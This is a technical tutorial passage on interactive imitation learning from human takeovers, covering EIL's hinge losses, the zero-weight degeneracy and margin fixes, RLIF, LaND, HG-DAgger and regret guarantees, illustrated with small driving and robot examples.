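Gradient descent can find such weights. At each step, it subtracts the features of any acceptable pair that costs too much and adds the features of any unacceptable pair that costs too little. If the takeover actions are in the wrong order, it subtracts the human's features and adds the learner's. Starting from $(0, 1, 0)$ with a step size of 1, the weights change as follows:

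$$(0,\,1,\,0) \;\to\; (0.1,\,0.4,\,-1) \;\to\; (1.3,\,0.2,\,0) \;\to\; (1.1,\,0.1,\,-1).$$

The loss rises from 0.6 to 0.96 because the first step is too large, then falls to 0.28 and finally to 0. The final weights are barely good enough. They give the unacceptable pair a cost of 0.02, and a slightly smaller wall proximity would make the same driving acceptable.

### Why weights of zero also give no loss

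The weights $(0, 0, 0)$ give every plan a cost of 0. The acceptable pair's cost is no more than $B$, so its loss is 0. The unacceptable pair's cost should be above $B$ but equals it, so its hinge is also $\max(0, 0 - 0) = 0$. The two takeover actions have equal costs, which makes their hinge 0 too. The total loss is therefore 0, the same as for the good weights, even though zero weights give the car no basis for choosing between plans.

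The counting objective avoids this problem because it treats a tie as a violation, so weights of zero get a count of 2. The hinge losses are zero for ties because they have no *margin*, a minimum amount by which each constraint must hold. This follows from the equations in both papers.

Wrong labels make this problem worse. With a linear score and $B = 0$, halving all the weights halves the loss without changing which plan has the lowest score. If a set of weights violates any constraint, shrinking them all reduces the loss, and setting them to zero removes it. So if the labels contradict each other and no other weights bring the loss to 0, the only way to minimize the loss is to set every weight to zero, and nothing is learned. Recorded takeovers nearly always include some wrong labels, as the choice of window showed.

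Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as is common with the hinge loss, doesn't fix this. Without a margin, the penalty makes zero weights the only optimum, even if the labels are perfect. Changing $B$ doesn't help either, because the weights $(0, 0, B)$ give every plan a cost of exactly $B$ and so a loss of 0. Spencer and colleagues note that the value of $B$ is unimportant because the constant feature absorbs it, but that feature also allows this useless solution for any $B$.

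Removing the constant feature causes a different problem in the example with $B = 0$. The weight on curvature would have to be negative and at least twice as large in magnitude as the weight on wall proximity, so the car would favor sharp turns. With $B = 1$ and no constant, the weights $(2, 0)$ satisfy all the constraints. Setting all weights to zero then gives a loss of 1 on the unacceptable pair, but the correction still contributes nothing in a tie.

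Spencer and colleagues' car learned to drive despite this problem. They trained all the methods from the same very bad starting weights, and gradient descent from a non-zero start can reach useful weights and stop there, as it does in the example. A program that starts at zero may never move away from it, because some implementations of the hinge have a gradient of zero at a tie. Their code may also have had a margin that the papers leave out, but this can't be checked because they do not appear to have released any code. *Module 7* (2022), a student survey of intervention methods, also gives the losses without a margin. Anyone who implements EIL from these descriptions should add a safeguard.

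#### A margin

The simplest remedy is to require each constraint to hold by at least $m$:

$$\max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - B + m), \qquad \max(0,\, B + m - Q_\theta(s,a)), \qquad \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a') + m).$$

The last expression applies only to alternatives $a' \neq a$, since no action can be cheaper than itself. With $m = 0.5$, zero weights have the loss they deserve:

| Weights | Violations counted | Loss without margin | Loss with $m = 0.5$ |
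|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| $(0, 0, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $(1.1, 0.1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| $(2, 0, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows a second benefit. Training no longer stops at weights that only just satisfy the constraints.

With $m = 1$, each hinge is at least as large as the violation it replaces, so a low loss guarantees few violations. The zero weights show that this guarantee fails without a margin. The size of the margin means little by itself, since doubling the weights doubles all the differences between scores. A penalty on large weights, which was harmful without a margin, now fixes the scale as usual.

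A constant margin is awkward for the imitation loss because some of the 64 plans are nearly identical. Forcing the supervisor's plan to beat both its closest neighbour and a plan that hits the wall by the same amount would distort the weights. Spencer and colleagues already measure the distance between paths to match the human's driving to a plan, so the margin could grow with that distance.

#### Fixed size or fixed targets

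Another remedy is to fix the size of the weights, for instance by requiring their squares to add up to 1. This excludes zero weights and leaves the hinge losses unchanged. But the allowed weights then lie on the surface of a sphere, which makes the problem non-convex, and EIL's theory relies on convex losses. Fixing only one weight keeps the problem convex. If the designer is sure that being close to a wall is bad, they can set the weight for closeness to 1 and let training find the others. Neither version is enough for a neural network, which can give every action the same score even when most of its weights are large.

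Training can also use fixed targets, such as $-1$ for acceptable pairs and $+1$ for unacceptable ones, and penalise any distance from them. A score of 0 everywhere is then wrong for every pair. Proxy Value Propagation, a later method that pairs the human's action with the rejected one, uses fixed targets. However, fixed targets are stricter than the constraints. The supervisor accepted all the driving in the acceptable region but did not say it was all equally good, and a target of $-1$ for every acceptable pair removes differences that the corrections might have taught.

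### What the threshold can change

The learner compares the costs of plans within a state. Neither the threshold $B$ nor the weight on the constant feature affects that comparison, since the constant feature adds the same amount to every plan and $B$ is used only during training, to determine which pairs still produce a loss. Removing $B$ after training would not change how the car drives.

The bounds loss therefore has to influence the driving indirectly, mostly through features that many states share. When the car gets too close to a wall in one corridor and the supervisor takes over, training raises the weight on wall proximity. This raises the cost of every plan that goes near a wall, in any corridor. An acceptable label lowers the cost of plans with similar features.

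The bounds loss can also raise the cost of the blamed action compared with others in the same state. This would happen even if the score were a table with a separate number for each state-action pair, but the label would then affect only that pair's entry. The car might switch to a nearly identical plan, hit the same wall, and need another takeover to rule that plan out. With 64 plans, this could repeat many times.

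A blamed label marks an action to avoid but doesn't specify what to do instead. The constraint keeps the car from repeating that action only where some other action costs $B$ or less. In the example, the weights $(1, 1, -0.5)$ give the acceptable pair a cost of $-0.2$ and the unacceptable pair a cost of 0.7, so the bounds loss is 0. At the takeover, the human's action costs 0.6 and the learner's costs 0.4. Labelling the learner's action unacceptable would change nothing, because 0.4 is already above the threshold $B$. The car would still choose that action over the human's, since it costs less.

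Only the imitation loss penalizes these weights, with a loss of 0.2. It is the part that ranks the actions in a dangerous state, where the bounds loss may put all of them above $B$. A supervisor who has only an emergency stop can therefore teach a car to avoid dangerous states, but the car's behaviour once it is in one depends on what its features happen to imply.

Shared features only help if they describe the danger well. Spencer and colleagues found that driving through the tip of a corner barely changes the features but is catastrophic. Their features are averages over a 15-step plan, so a plan that leaves the track for one step raises the out-of-bounds feature by only $1/15$. The weight on that feature has to be very large before the penalty for that step outweighs the benefit of a smoother path. A neural network that takes the individual states as input could do better, but it would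 need more labels to learn what the hand-written features already encode.

The design of the score also determines how much of what the learner learns carries over to other situations and actions. In a later experiment on a video-game race track, Spencer and colleagues used eight features of the current image and gave each of the three steering angles its own weights, 27 numbers including the constants. Penalizing a left turn then affects left turns in other places where the image gives similar features, but it doesn't directly change the score for going straight or turning right. Even the constants can change which action has the lowest score, because each steering angle has its own.

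### A takeover as a penalty

Reinforcement learning can treat a takeover as a penalty, as Pronovost and colleagues do with an emergency stop. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave a reward of $-1$ to the step just before a takeover and 0 to steps that did not prompt one. They then used an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to train on all the data, including the supervisor's actions. This required no reward for the task itself.

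Such an algorithm estimates a value $V(s,a)$ for each action. In the simplest case, where an action always leads to the same next state $s'$,

$$V(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} V(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less (0.99 in Luo and colleagues' experiments). This is the Bellman consistency that EIL drops, and it carries the penalty back to earlier steps.

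Suppose the 50-step example run is the only one available and the learner would always repeat it. The last step before the takeover has a value of $-1$, step 36 has $-0.99^{14} \approx -0.87$, and the first step has $-0.61$. It takes other runs to show that the driving went wrong at step 36. If only one in five runs through a state ends in a takeover 30 steps later, and the others end without one, the value of that state is about $-0.15$.

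EIL uses the window to assign blame to earlier steps, and its score accounts for future steps only through its features. This worked on the test car because each action was a plan whose features covered the next 15 steps. For a robot that chooses one small movement at a time, the features of the current action may show little about where that action leads.

#### What RLIF assumes about the supervisor

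In Luo and colleagues' model, the supervisor has two policies. One determines how they act when they take over, and the other, the reference policy, is the standard by which they judge the learner. The supervisor is likely to take over if their own action $\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)$ looks better than the learner's by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } V_{\text{ref}}(s, \pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > V_{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta, \\ 1 - \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

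The value $V_{\text{ref}}$ measures how well things would go under the reference policy after the action. The theory assumes that the supervisor's own driving would pass the test, and requires $\beta$ above 0.5. The simulations mostly used 0.95. The supervisor doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as their takeovers tend to follow bad actions. For example, a person may well see that a robot is about to drop something without being able to operate the robot any better.

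This model allows for supervisor mistakes that EIL's does not. With $\beta = 0.95$, the supervisor takes over for no reason in 5 per cent of acceptable steps. Reinforcement learning can average these mistakes out, since bad actions still lead to far more takeovers. EIL, however, also labels the 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The chance that an acceptable step falls within 15 steps of a random takeover is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54 per cent, so EIL would mislabel more than half of a perfect learner's steps.

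Luo and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$ on the real task. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \min\{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{exp}})\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the shortfall of the better of two policies, the one the supervisor judges by and the one they act on. The second is the loss added by the supervisor's tolerance, where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with those two policies. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1 - \gamma$ multiplies the tolerance by 100, so a lenient supervisor can make the guarantee very weak. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the policy with the fewest discounted takeovers, which a real training run may not do.

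The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the shortfall of the policy the supervisor acts on. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but this doesn't quite follow, because they compare two upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't by itself mean a smaller loss. The $\epsilon$ in the RLIF bound is also the larger of two disagreement rates, so the second term of that bound can exceed DAgger's. The more useful lesson is that RLIF can outperform the supervisor when the supervisor is better at judging than at acting.

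#### How well it worked

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation, using programs as supervisors that judged well despite acting badly. The table gives results for the weakest supervisor in each task. Pen scores are success rates in per cent, and the others are on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. Behaviour cloning did not use the supervisor.

| Task | Supervisor's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
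|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

HG-DAgger did worse than plain cloning in all three tasks because it copied bad corrections. RLIF did much better than either. The comparison with random takeovers suggests that the timing of the takeovers provided most of the useful information in the first two tasks.

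The hopping result is harder to interpret because RLIF still scored 75 with random takeovers, which contain no information about the learner's mistakes. A likely reason is that training started with 50 demonstrations from an expert dataset, all with a reward of 0. These showed much better behaviour than the poor supervisor did. The learner's own steps sometimes got a penalty and the demonstrations never did, so the rewards favoured imitating the demonstrations regardless of when the takeovers happened.

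The supervisor's judgement also mattered a lot. In the walking task with the weakest supervisor, the score fell from 103 to 67 when Luo and colleagues replaced the reference the supervisor judged by with one at 60 per cent of expert level, and to 34 with one at 10 per cent. RLIF can work without good corrections, but only if the takeovers come at the right moments.

RLIF took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres on a real robot arm supervised by a person, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate. Both tasks started from five imperfect demonstrations.

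Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had less success with RLIF in *Q-OIL*. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting an object and moving a can, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. The peg task allowed a similar number of steps, at most 12,000 (20 minutes at ten actions a second), but its runs lasted no more than 50 steps, while one of the *Q-OIL* tasks took about 400. A penalty for takeovers may not be enough to teach a long task quickly, especially if the learner rarely finishes it.

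The penalty doesn't have to be the same for every takeover. Human-AI Co-pilot Optimization, a driving method that *Module 7* describes alongside EIL, bases it on the angle between the learner's action and the human's:

$$C = 1 - \cos(\text{angle between the two actions}).$$

Opposite actions get a penalty of 2, and actions in the same direction get 0. Smaller differences in direction get smaller penalties, but the formula ignores the strength of the actions. If the learner brakes gently and the human brakes hard, and neither steers, the takeover gets no penalty. The method then spreads the penalties backwards with the same kind of update as RLIF.

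Spreading a signal backwards can also do harm. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave the learner a bonus for steps under human control, to encourage it to explore what the person had shown. With ordinary value updates, the bonus spread to the states before the takeover, so the learner learned high values for the mistakes that had made the person step in. On a simple 20-by-20 grid, the resulting policy got stuck on the way to the goal. They solved this by using two value estimates. One learns only from the task reward and supplies the value of future states, while the other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the policy. The bonus then applies only to the human's actions, much as each of EIL's labels applies only to its own step.

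## Training in repeated rounds and what the guarantee covers

The losses above fit a score to existing labels. Once the car drives with the new score, it reaches new places and makes new mistakes, which the old labels may not cover. EIL therefore alternates between driving and fitting.

### The training loop

Spencer and colleagues begin with three empty sets of labelled steps and any starting policy. Each round then goes as follows:

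1. The learner drives with its current weights until the run ends or the supervisor takes over.
2. If the supervisor takes over, the computer also records the correction.
3. The program labels the new steps and adds them to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Training minimises the bounds loss plus $\lambda$ times the imitation loss on the whole collection. The result is the next round's weights.

After $N$ rounds, EIL returns whichever of the $N$ policies did best on validation. The last refit produces one more set of weights, fitted to all the data, but the algorithm as written leaves them out of this selection, and the car has never driven with them.

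Step 4 uses the old data as well as the new because a car that has stopped hitting a wall no longer produces examples of hitting it. If training used only the latest run, the car could start hitting the wall again.

On the physical test car, a round was one short run, and the car went through 24 of them. Spencer and colleagues trained separately on a straight hallway and a sharp corner, gave every method one full example run, and started each run from roughly the same place. A program could also refit the policy after every step, but they chose whole runs because these are easier to repeat.

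### Why the learner has to do the driving

The cloned drone had no examples of escaping from a tree, and Ross and colleagues found a similar problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. A policy cloned from a planning program often got stuck against obstacles, and more data from the planner didn't help. The DAgger policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labeled those situations with actions for getting free. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by the human expert also brought no improvement, but after 15 rounds DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

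EIL depends on the learner's driving even more than DAgger does, since its implicit labels describe what the learner did. A takeover of another car shows a mistake that the learner may never make. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, trained a pavement robot from the moments when a person switched off its autonomy. They note that any controller can collect such data, but that the robot's current policy is ideal because the stops then come from its own failures. After the robot drove 1.3 kilometres of new pavement and trained on the data, its average distance between stops on that same stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres. Some of that gain may be familiarity with the route.

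Foster and colleagues showed that the gap between cloning and interaction can close when the learner can represent the expert's policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help*, later studied learners that can represent only the expert's value function, meaning the total reward each action would lead to. They proved that such a learner can match the expert's performance if it can ask for the expert's action in the states it visits. If it has only recorded expert runs, the data it needs can grow with the complexity of the expert's policy or the number of states. In their simulations, the interactive method had the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

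This fits EIL fairly well, since EIL also learns a score without trying to reproduce the expert's whole policy. But the theorem doesn't carry over directly, because EIL's supervisor shows actions only during takeovers and EIL's score is not a value function.

### Regret, and a short proof

The loop is hard to analyse because the weights affect the data. To handle this, Spencer and colleagues treat training as a repeated game, as Ross and colleagues did for DAgger. In round $i$ the learner commits to weights $\theta_i$, drives, and then receives a loss function $\ell_i$. For any weights $\theta$, $\ell_i(\theta)$ is their expected loss on the steps that the round-$i$ policy produces. So $\ell_i(\theta_i)$ is the round-$i$ policy's expected loss on its own driving, which is what matters.

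*Regret* compares the learner's losses with those of the best single set of weights, chosen with hindsight:

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta_i) - \epsilon_N, \qquad \epsilon_N = \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $\gamma_N$ is the average regret and $\epsilon_N$ is the *hindsight loss*. A method has "no regret" if $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. EIL's method is *follow-the-leader*, which always plays whatever would have done best so far:

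$$\theta_{i+1} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{i} \ell_j(\theta).$$

That is step 4 of the loop, except for a minor difference in weighting. The formula weights every round equally, while a pooled dataset gives long runs more weight.

The theorem is that at least one policy in the sequence has a loss, on its own driving, of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. For the proof, note that the smallest of $N$ numbers can't exceed their average. Then rearrange the definition of regret:

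$$\min_i \ell_i(\theta_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta_i) \;=\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

Suppose three rounds have losses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the best fixed weights would have averaged 0.2. The learner's average loss is about 0.33, so its average regret is about 0.13, and the theorem guarantees that at least one policy has a loss of at most about 0.33. The second and third policies both qualify, but the three losses already show that. The theorem becomes useful over many rounds, because if average regret shrinks to zero, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights, and at least one policy must have a loss near or below that level.

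The guarantee does not cover the best fixed weights. The 0.2 is their loss on roads reached under other policies, and a car driving with these weights might reach different roads.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to the last policy. Cheng (2018) argues in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* that a related family of methods doesn't always improve from round to round and converge. Convergence depends on a stability condition, which regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, can help to meet. If the policies don't converge, someone has to find the good one in the sequence. Ross and colleagues point out that picking a policy at random satisfies the same bound on average, so in the example a random pick has an expected loss of 0.33.

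Choosing a policy by validation should do better than choosing one at random, but the validation has to estimate $\ell_i(\theta_i)$, the loss of each policy on the states it reaches when it drives. A fixed set of recorded steps doesn't do this, because it tests every policy on the same states. The loop already provides a rough estimate, which is the loss of $\theta_i$ on run $i$, computed before the refit. One run is a noisy sample, so it makes sense to run the few best candidates again with the supervisor watching.

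### Bounds loss, imitation loss, or both

The proof never uses the form of the loss, so Spencer and colleagues apply it to three versions of EIL.

With the bounds loss alone, some policy comes within $\gamma_N$ of the lowest bounds loss available in hindsight. This version needs only a signal that the learner has left the acceptable region, such as an emergency stop, so nobody has to demonstrate a correction. Spencer and colleagues describe the result as learning a near-optimal policy from yes-or-no feedback, which is a weaker claim than it sounds because the policy is near-optimal only as measured by the bounds loss.

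With the imitation loss alone, as in HG-DAgger, some policy copies recoveries nearly as well as possible in the states where the human takes over from it. Spencer and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that this policy may still need a takeover on every run.

When both losses are used, the theorem applies to their weighted sum. Neither loss can be negative, so a single policy has a bounds loss of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ and an imitation loss of at most $(\epsilon_N + \gamma_N)/\lambda$. The two separate results don't guarantee this, because the round that is best at staying acceptable may not be the best at recovering.

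*LaND* is a practical example of learning from stops alone, although it uses a different loss. Its neural network takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, and predicts the probability that the person will have switched the autonomy off by each coming step. The robot picks the sequence whose probabilities have the lowest sum, carries out the first command and plans again. This replaces the fixed blame window, since the network learns which commands lead to a stop.

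Kahn and colleagues trained it on 17.4 kilometres of driving with 1,926 stops, which took about six hours to collect. Stops were a small share of the data, so the team filled half of each training batch with sequences that ended in one. On 2.3 kilometres of pavement the robot had never seen, it averaged 87.5 metres between stops. Behaviour cloning on the same dataset averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement learning method with a penalty of $-1$ per stop averaged 2.0.

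The comparison somewhat favours *LaND*. The dataset came from robots driving themselves, so the cloned policy copied acceptable robot driving rather than a skilled person's. Kahn and colleagues also had to rebuild the reinforcement learning method from other people's code. Still, the robot went 87.5 metres on unfamiliar pavement, so it clearly learned a good deal from the times people switched it off.

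### Linear scores and neural networks

The proof assumes low regret, and the usual results that guarantee low regret require convex losses. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Spencer and colleagues assume that the score $Q_\theta$ is convex in its parameters, which makes the acceptable hinge, $\max(0, Q_\theta - B)$, convex. It doesn't guarantee that the unacceptable hinge, $\max(0, B - Q_\theta)$, is convex, because the score appears there with a minus sign. That guarantee requires the score to be concave, meaning that it curves the other way.

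If $Q_\theta = \theta^2$ and $B = 1$, the unacceptable hinge is 0 at $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$ but 1 at the midpoint, so it is not convex. Both hinges are convex in general only when the score is linear in its parameters, plus a constant.

The theory covers the test car's weighted sum of features and the later video-game experiment, where the learner fitted a linear score to features taken from the expert's network. It doesn't cover a learner that trains its own neural network. Spencer and colleagues say in a footnote that the update still runs on neural networks, as other researchers had found with similar methods. *LaND* supports the idea that networks can learn from this kind of signal, but it doesn't support the guarantee.

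Part of the guarantee still holds for neural networks. The inequality in the proof applies to any model, because the smallest loss is never greater than the average. But with a neural network, the average is no longer guaranteed to approach the hindsight loss. Anyone training one can still plot the loss on each new run before the refit to see whether it is falling.

### How fast regret shrinks

Linear scores also fall outside the regret bound that Spencer and colleagues cite for follow-the-leader. Under that bound, average regret shrinks roughly as $1/N$, provided the losses are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Hinges consist of straight pieces, so they don't meet this condition. The lecture notes *Online Convex Optimization* give a simple case with straight-line losses in which follow-the-leader's average regret never shrinks.

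To put that case in EIL's terms, suppose one state-action pair has a score $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, with $B = 0$ and the margin $m = 1$ suggested earlier. An acceptable label gives a loss of $1 + w$, and an unacceptable one gives $1 - w$. In the first run, half the steps involve this pair, all with acceptable labels, and the other steps have zero loss. Every later run consists only of this pair, which the supervisor alternately rejects and accepts.

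After the first run the best score is $-1$, and the next label is unacceptable, which gives a loss of 2. The refit moves the score to $1$, and the next label is acceptable, which again gives a loss of 2. This pattern repeats indefinitely, while a fixed score of 0 would have given a loss of 1 per round. The supervisor in this example is contrived, but the missing curvature allows the score to jump between extremes in this way.

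Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to every round's loss provides the curvature. With a penalty of $w^2/2$, the score after $i$ rounds is only $1/(2i)$ from 0, and the regret shrinks toward 0. So combining a margin with a weight penalty fixes this part of the theory as well as ruling out the zero-weights solution. Ross and colleagues used such a penalty in both of their video game experiments.

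The other option is online gradient descent, which takes a small step after each round instead of refitting everything. It works with plain convex losses if the weights and gradients stay bounded, but its average regret shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constants, average regret after 24 rounds is about 0.04 at the fast rate and 0.20 at this slower one.

All of this assumes that the learner sees the exact expected loss of each policy, as if it drove infinitely many runs per round. With $m_r$ runs per round, Ross and colleagues' version of the bound for DAgger adds a term that holds with probability $1 - \delta$:

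$$\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m_r N}},$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. Spencer and colleagues note that their proof extends in the same way. For 24 rounds of one run each and 95 per cent confidence, the extra term is half of $\ell_{\max}$. Bringing it down to a twentieth would take about 2,400 runs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly cautions that DAgger's bounds don't guarantee performance from finite data. The test car learned in far fewer runs than that, so the bound is very pessimistic, but it also means that the theorem can't explain the car's success.

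### When the labels conflict

Even with zero regret, the guarantee is useful only if the hindsight loss is low. Suppose the supervisor rejects a pair in 30 per cent of cases and allows it in the rest. With a margin of 1, even the best fixed score for that pair incurs an average loss of 0.6 per step, which further rounds cannot reduce. Without a margin, weights of zero always achieve a hindsight loss of zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

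Conflicts like this are probably common with real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 steps. They used a separately trained value function to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was, and the actions scored almost equally well whether or not the person stepped in. Recent progress did differ, and people tended to step in when the robot had stalled or was losing ground. The same movement in the same position can therefore be acceptable in a run that is going well and lead to a takeover in one that has been stuck for a while. A score that depends only on the current state and action can't fit both labels. Adding recent progress to the state might remove some of the conflict.

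Ordinary drivers may intervene even less consistently. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) borrows the idea that driving is good enough when the human doesn't intervene, but it avoids learning a policy from takeovers because average drivers can't be expected to intervene consistently.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, three of EIL's authors, met the same issue in a more general method for learning from corrections (*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, 2021). They assume that the total hindsight loss is zero or grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. This assumption fails for one of the losses they consider, and the bound then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They call that bound vacuous and use a different proof.

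### Low loss with a takeover in every run

The most serious gap is between the bounds loss and EIL's goal of avoiding takeovers. As in the example with two plans, an action can score above $B$ and still be the lowest-scoring action available. The bounds loss is then zero, but the car repeats the action.

For example, a left turn at a junction might lead into a dead end where the supervisor always takes over. The car has only ever turned left. The left turn has a score of 1, correctly above the threshold of 0. The right turn would be fine, but it has no label and happens to have a score of 2. The car picks the turn with the lower score, so it goes left again. If the score also ranks the supervisor's correction first in the dead end, every hinge is zero, even with a margin of 1, and the refit has nothing to improve. The theorem holds, with zero regret and zero hindsight loss, but the supervisor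 still takes over in every run.

Shared features make this less likely in practice, since acceptable right turns elsewhere would lower the score of this one. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, which depends on the features.

Schmittle and colleagues use a loss without this gap. Let $\Delta(a)$ measure how bad action $a$ is according to the teacher's feedback, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the lowest $\Delta$. Written for a learner that minimises cost, their loss is

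$$\max_a \big[\Delta(a) + Q_\theta(s,\hat a) - Q_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

The learner's chosen action never has a higher cost than $\hat a$, so the loss is at least $\Delta$ of the chosen action. A low loss therefore does mean that the learner chose well, as judged by the feedback. But the teacher has to give some indication of what would have been better, which an emergency stop doesn't. Their method also applies no loss when the teacher stays silent, so it learns nothing from silence, which EIL treats as approval.

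For EIL itself, a margin allows a partial repair. Every unacceptable step either has a score above $B$ or costs at least $m$ in the bounds loss. So, averaged over the learner's steps,

$$\text{share unacceptable} \;\le\; \text{share with a score above } B \;+\; \frac{\text{average bounds loss}}{m}.$$

With a 15-step window and 50-step runs, each takeover makes 30 per cent of a run unacceptable. To guarantee that at most one run in ten has a takeover, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.03.

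The car can log the first term on the right while driving, without a supervisor. It always takes the lowest-scoring plan, so if that plan's score is above $B$, the scores of all 64 plans are. If this happens often, a low training loss doesn't justify expecting few takeovers.

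## Testing the implicit signal against copying alone

A car trained only to copy corrections learns what to do after a takeover, but its loss doesn't reward it for avoiding the need for one. Spencer and colleagues built a small decision tree that shows the worst case of this problem.

### A counterexample with two decisions

The learner starts in state $s_0$ and goes left or right. Going left leads to $s_1$, where it chooses between left and right again, while going right avoids $s_1$. The supervisor doesn't consider $s_1$ good enough, so whenever the learner arrives there, they take over and go left.

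There are four possible policies. Spencer and colleagues penalize a policy by 1 for every bad state and by 1 for every action that differs from the supervisor's, counting only the states the policy reaches.

| Choice at $s_0$ | Choice at $s_1$ | Takeover | Bounds loss | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | every run | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | every run | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | never | 0 | 0 |
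| Right | Right | never | 0 | 0 |

The first policy copies the correction perfectly but still needs a human takeover in every run. HG-DAgger uses only the last column, where this policy ties with the two that never need help. If the learner happens to start out going left at $s_0$, further rounds only add more copies of the same correction at $s_1$, which give it no signal to change its choice at $s_0$.

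The example works only if $s_0$ has no label, and a single full demonstration would supply one. The person would go right at the start, the first policy would have a copying loss of 1, and HG-DAgger would learn to go right. This matters because HG-DAgger normally starts with some human data. Kelly and colleagues began with a policy cloned from 10,000 labels. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, found that 20,000 steps of human driving were too few to give HG-DAgger basic driving skills in their simulator, and used 30,000.

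Demonstrations reduce the problem to places that the learner reaches and the person never did, which is a much milder failure than a takeover in every run. Suppose the person always takes a bend on the inside, but the learner copies imperfectly and drifts to the outside. The supervisor tolerates the outside line, so neither demonstrations nor corrections cover it. HG-DAgger then has no label at the point where braking would prevent a takeover further on. The learner may still brake there if its policy generalises from the inside line.

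The table also makes EIL look safer than it is. It penalises a policy for the bad states it enters, whereas EIL's training minimises hinge losses on a score. As in the dead-end example, these losses can all be zero while the car keeps going left. One demonstration at $s_0$ would fix this too, because the imitation loss would push the score for right below the score for left. The tree therefore proves that copying corrections can leave the mistake at $s_0$ uncorrected, but it doesn't prove that EIL's hinges always correct it.

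### The simulated driving tests

Spencer and colleagues compared EIL with HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning in a simulator of their small racing car. All four methods used the real car's 64 plans and linear score. Each started with one full example run, so HG-DAgger was not in the position of the learner in the tree. The car had to follow a rough reference path down a straight hallway and around a sharp right turn. The path could run through obstacles, so the car could not rely on following it exactly.

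The supervisor was a program with hand-tuned weights on the same features as the learner. It computed the cost of each plan the learner chose, took over when the cost exceeded a fixed limit, and handed back control when the cost fell below that limit.

EIL did best on both stretches of road, whether Spencer and colleagues counted all the steps driven or only those in which the expert supplied an action. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same total number of steps but needed fewer expert actions. The hallway was harder than the corner because most of its states look alike and the few that matter take longer to come across.

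HG-DAgger is EIL without the bounds loss, so Spencer and colleagues credit the gain largely to implicit feedback. This inference is reasonable because the two methods initially differed only in that loss. However, their data diverged after the first round because each learner made its own mistakes and prompted its own takeovers.

Their measure of success needs some care:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_E(s, a_L) - Q_E(s, a_E)\big].$$

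Here $Q_E$ is the supervisor's own cost, $a_L$ is the learner's plan and $a_E$ is the supervisor's. The error is the average extra cost of the learner's choices, and it is zero when the learner always picks a plan as good as the supervisor's. Spencer and colleagues computed it on a fixed set of states, which makes the comparison less noisy but doesn't test the learner on the states its own driving leads to. The experiment shows that implicit labels helped the learner rank plans more like the supervisor does. Because the error doesn't count takeovers, it doesn't show whether the supervisor had less to do afterwards.

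The setting also helped EIL because the supervisor's limit was a threshold on a linear score, the form of boundary EIL tries to learn. Some set of weights would therefore have reproduced the limit perfectly. But the supervising program reacted at once, so only the learner's last plan before a takeover had exceeded the limit. EIL nevertheless labelled the last 15 steps unacceptable, so about 14 labels in every full window were wrong.

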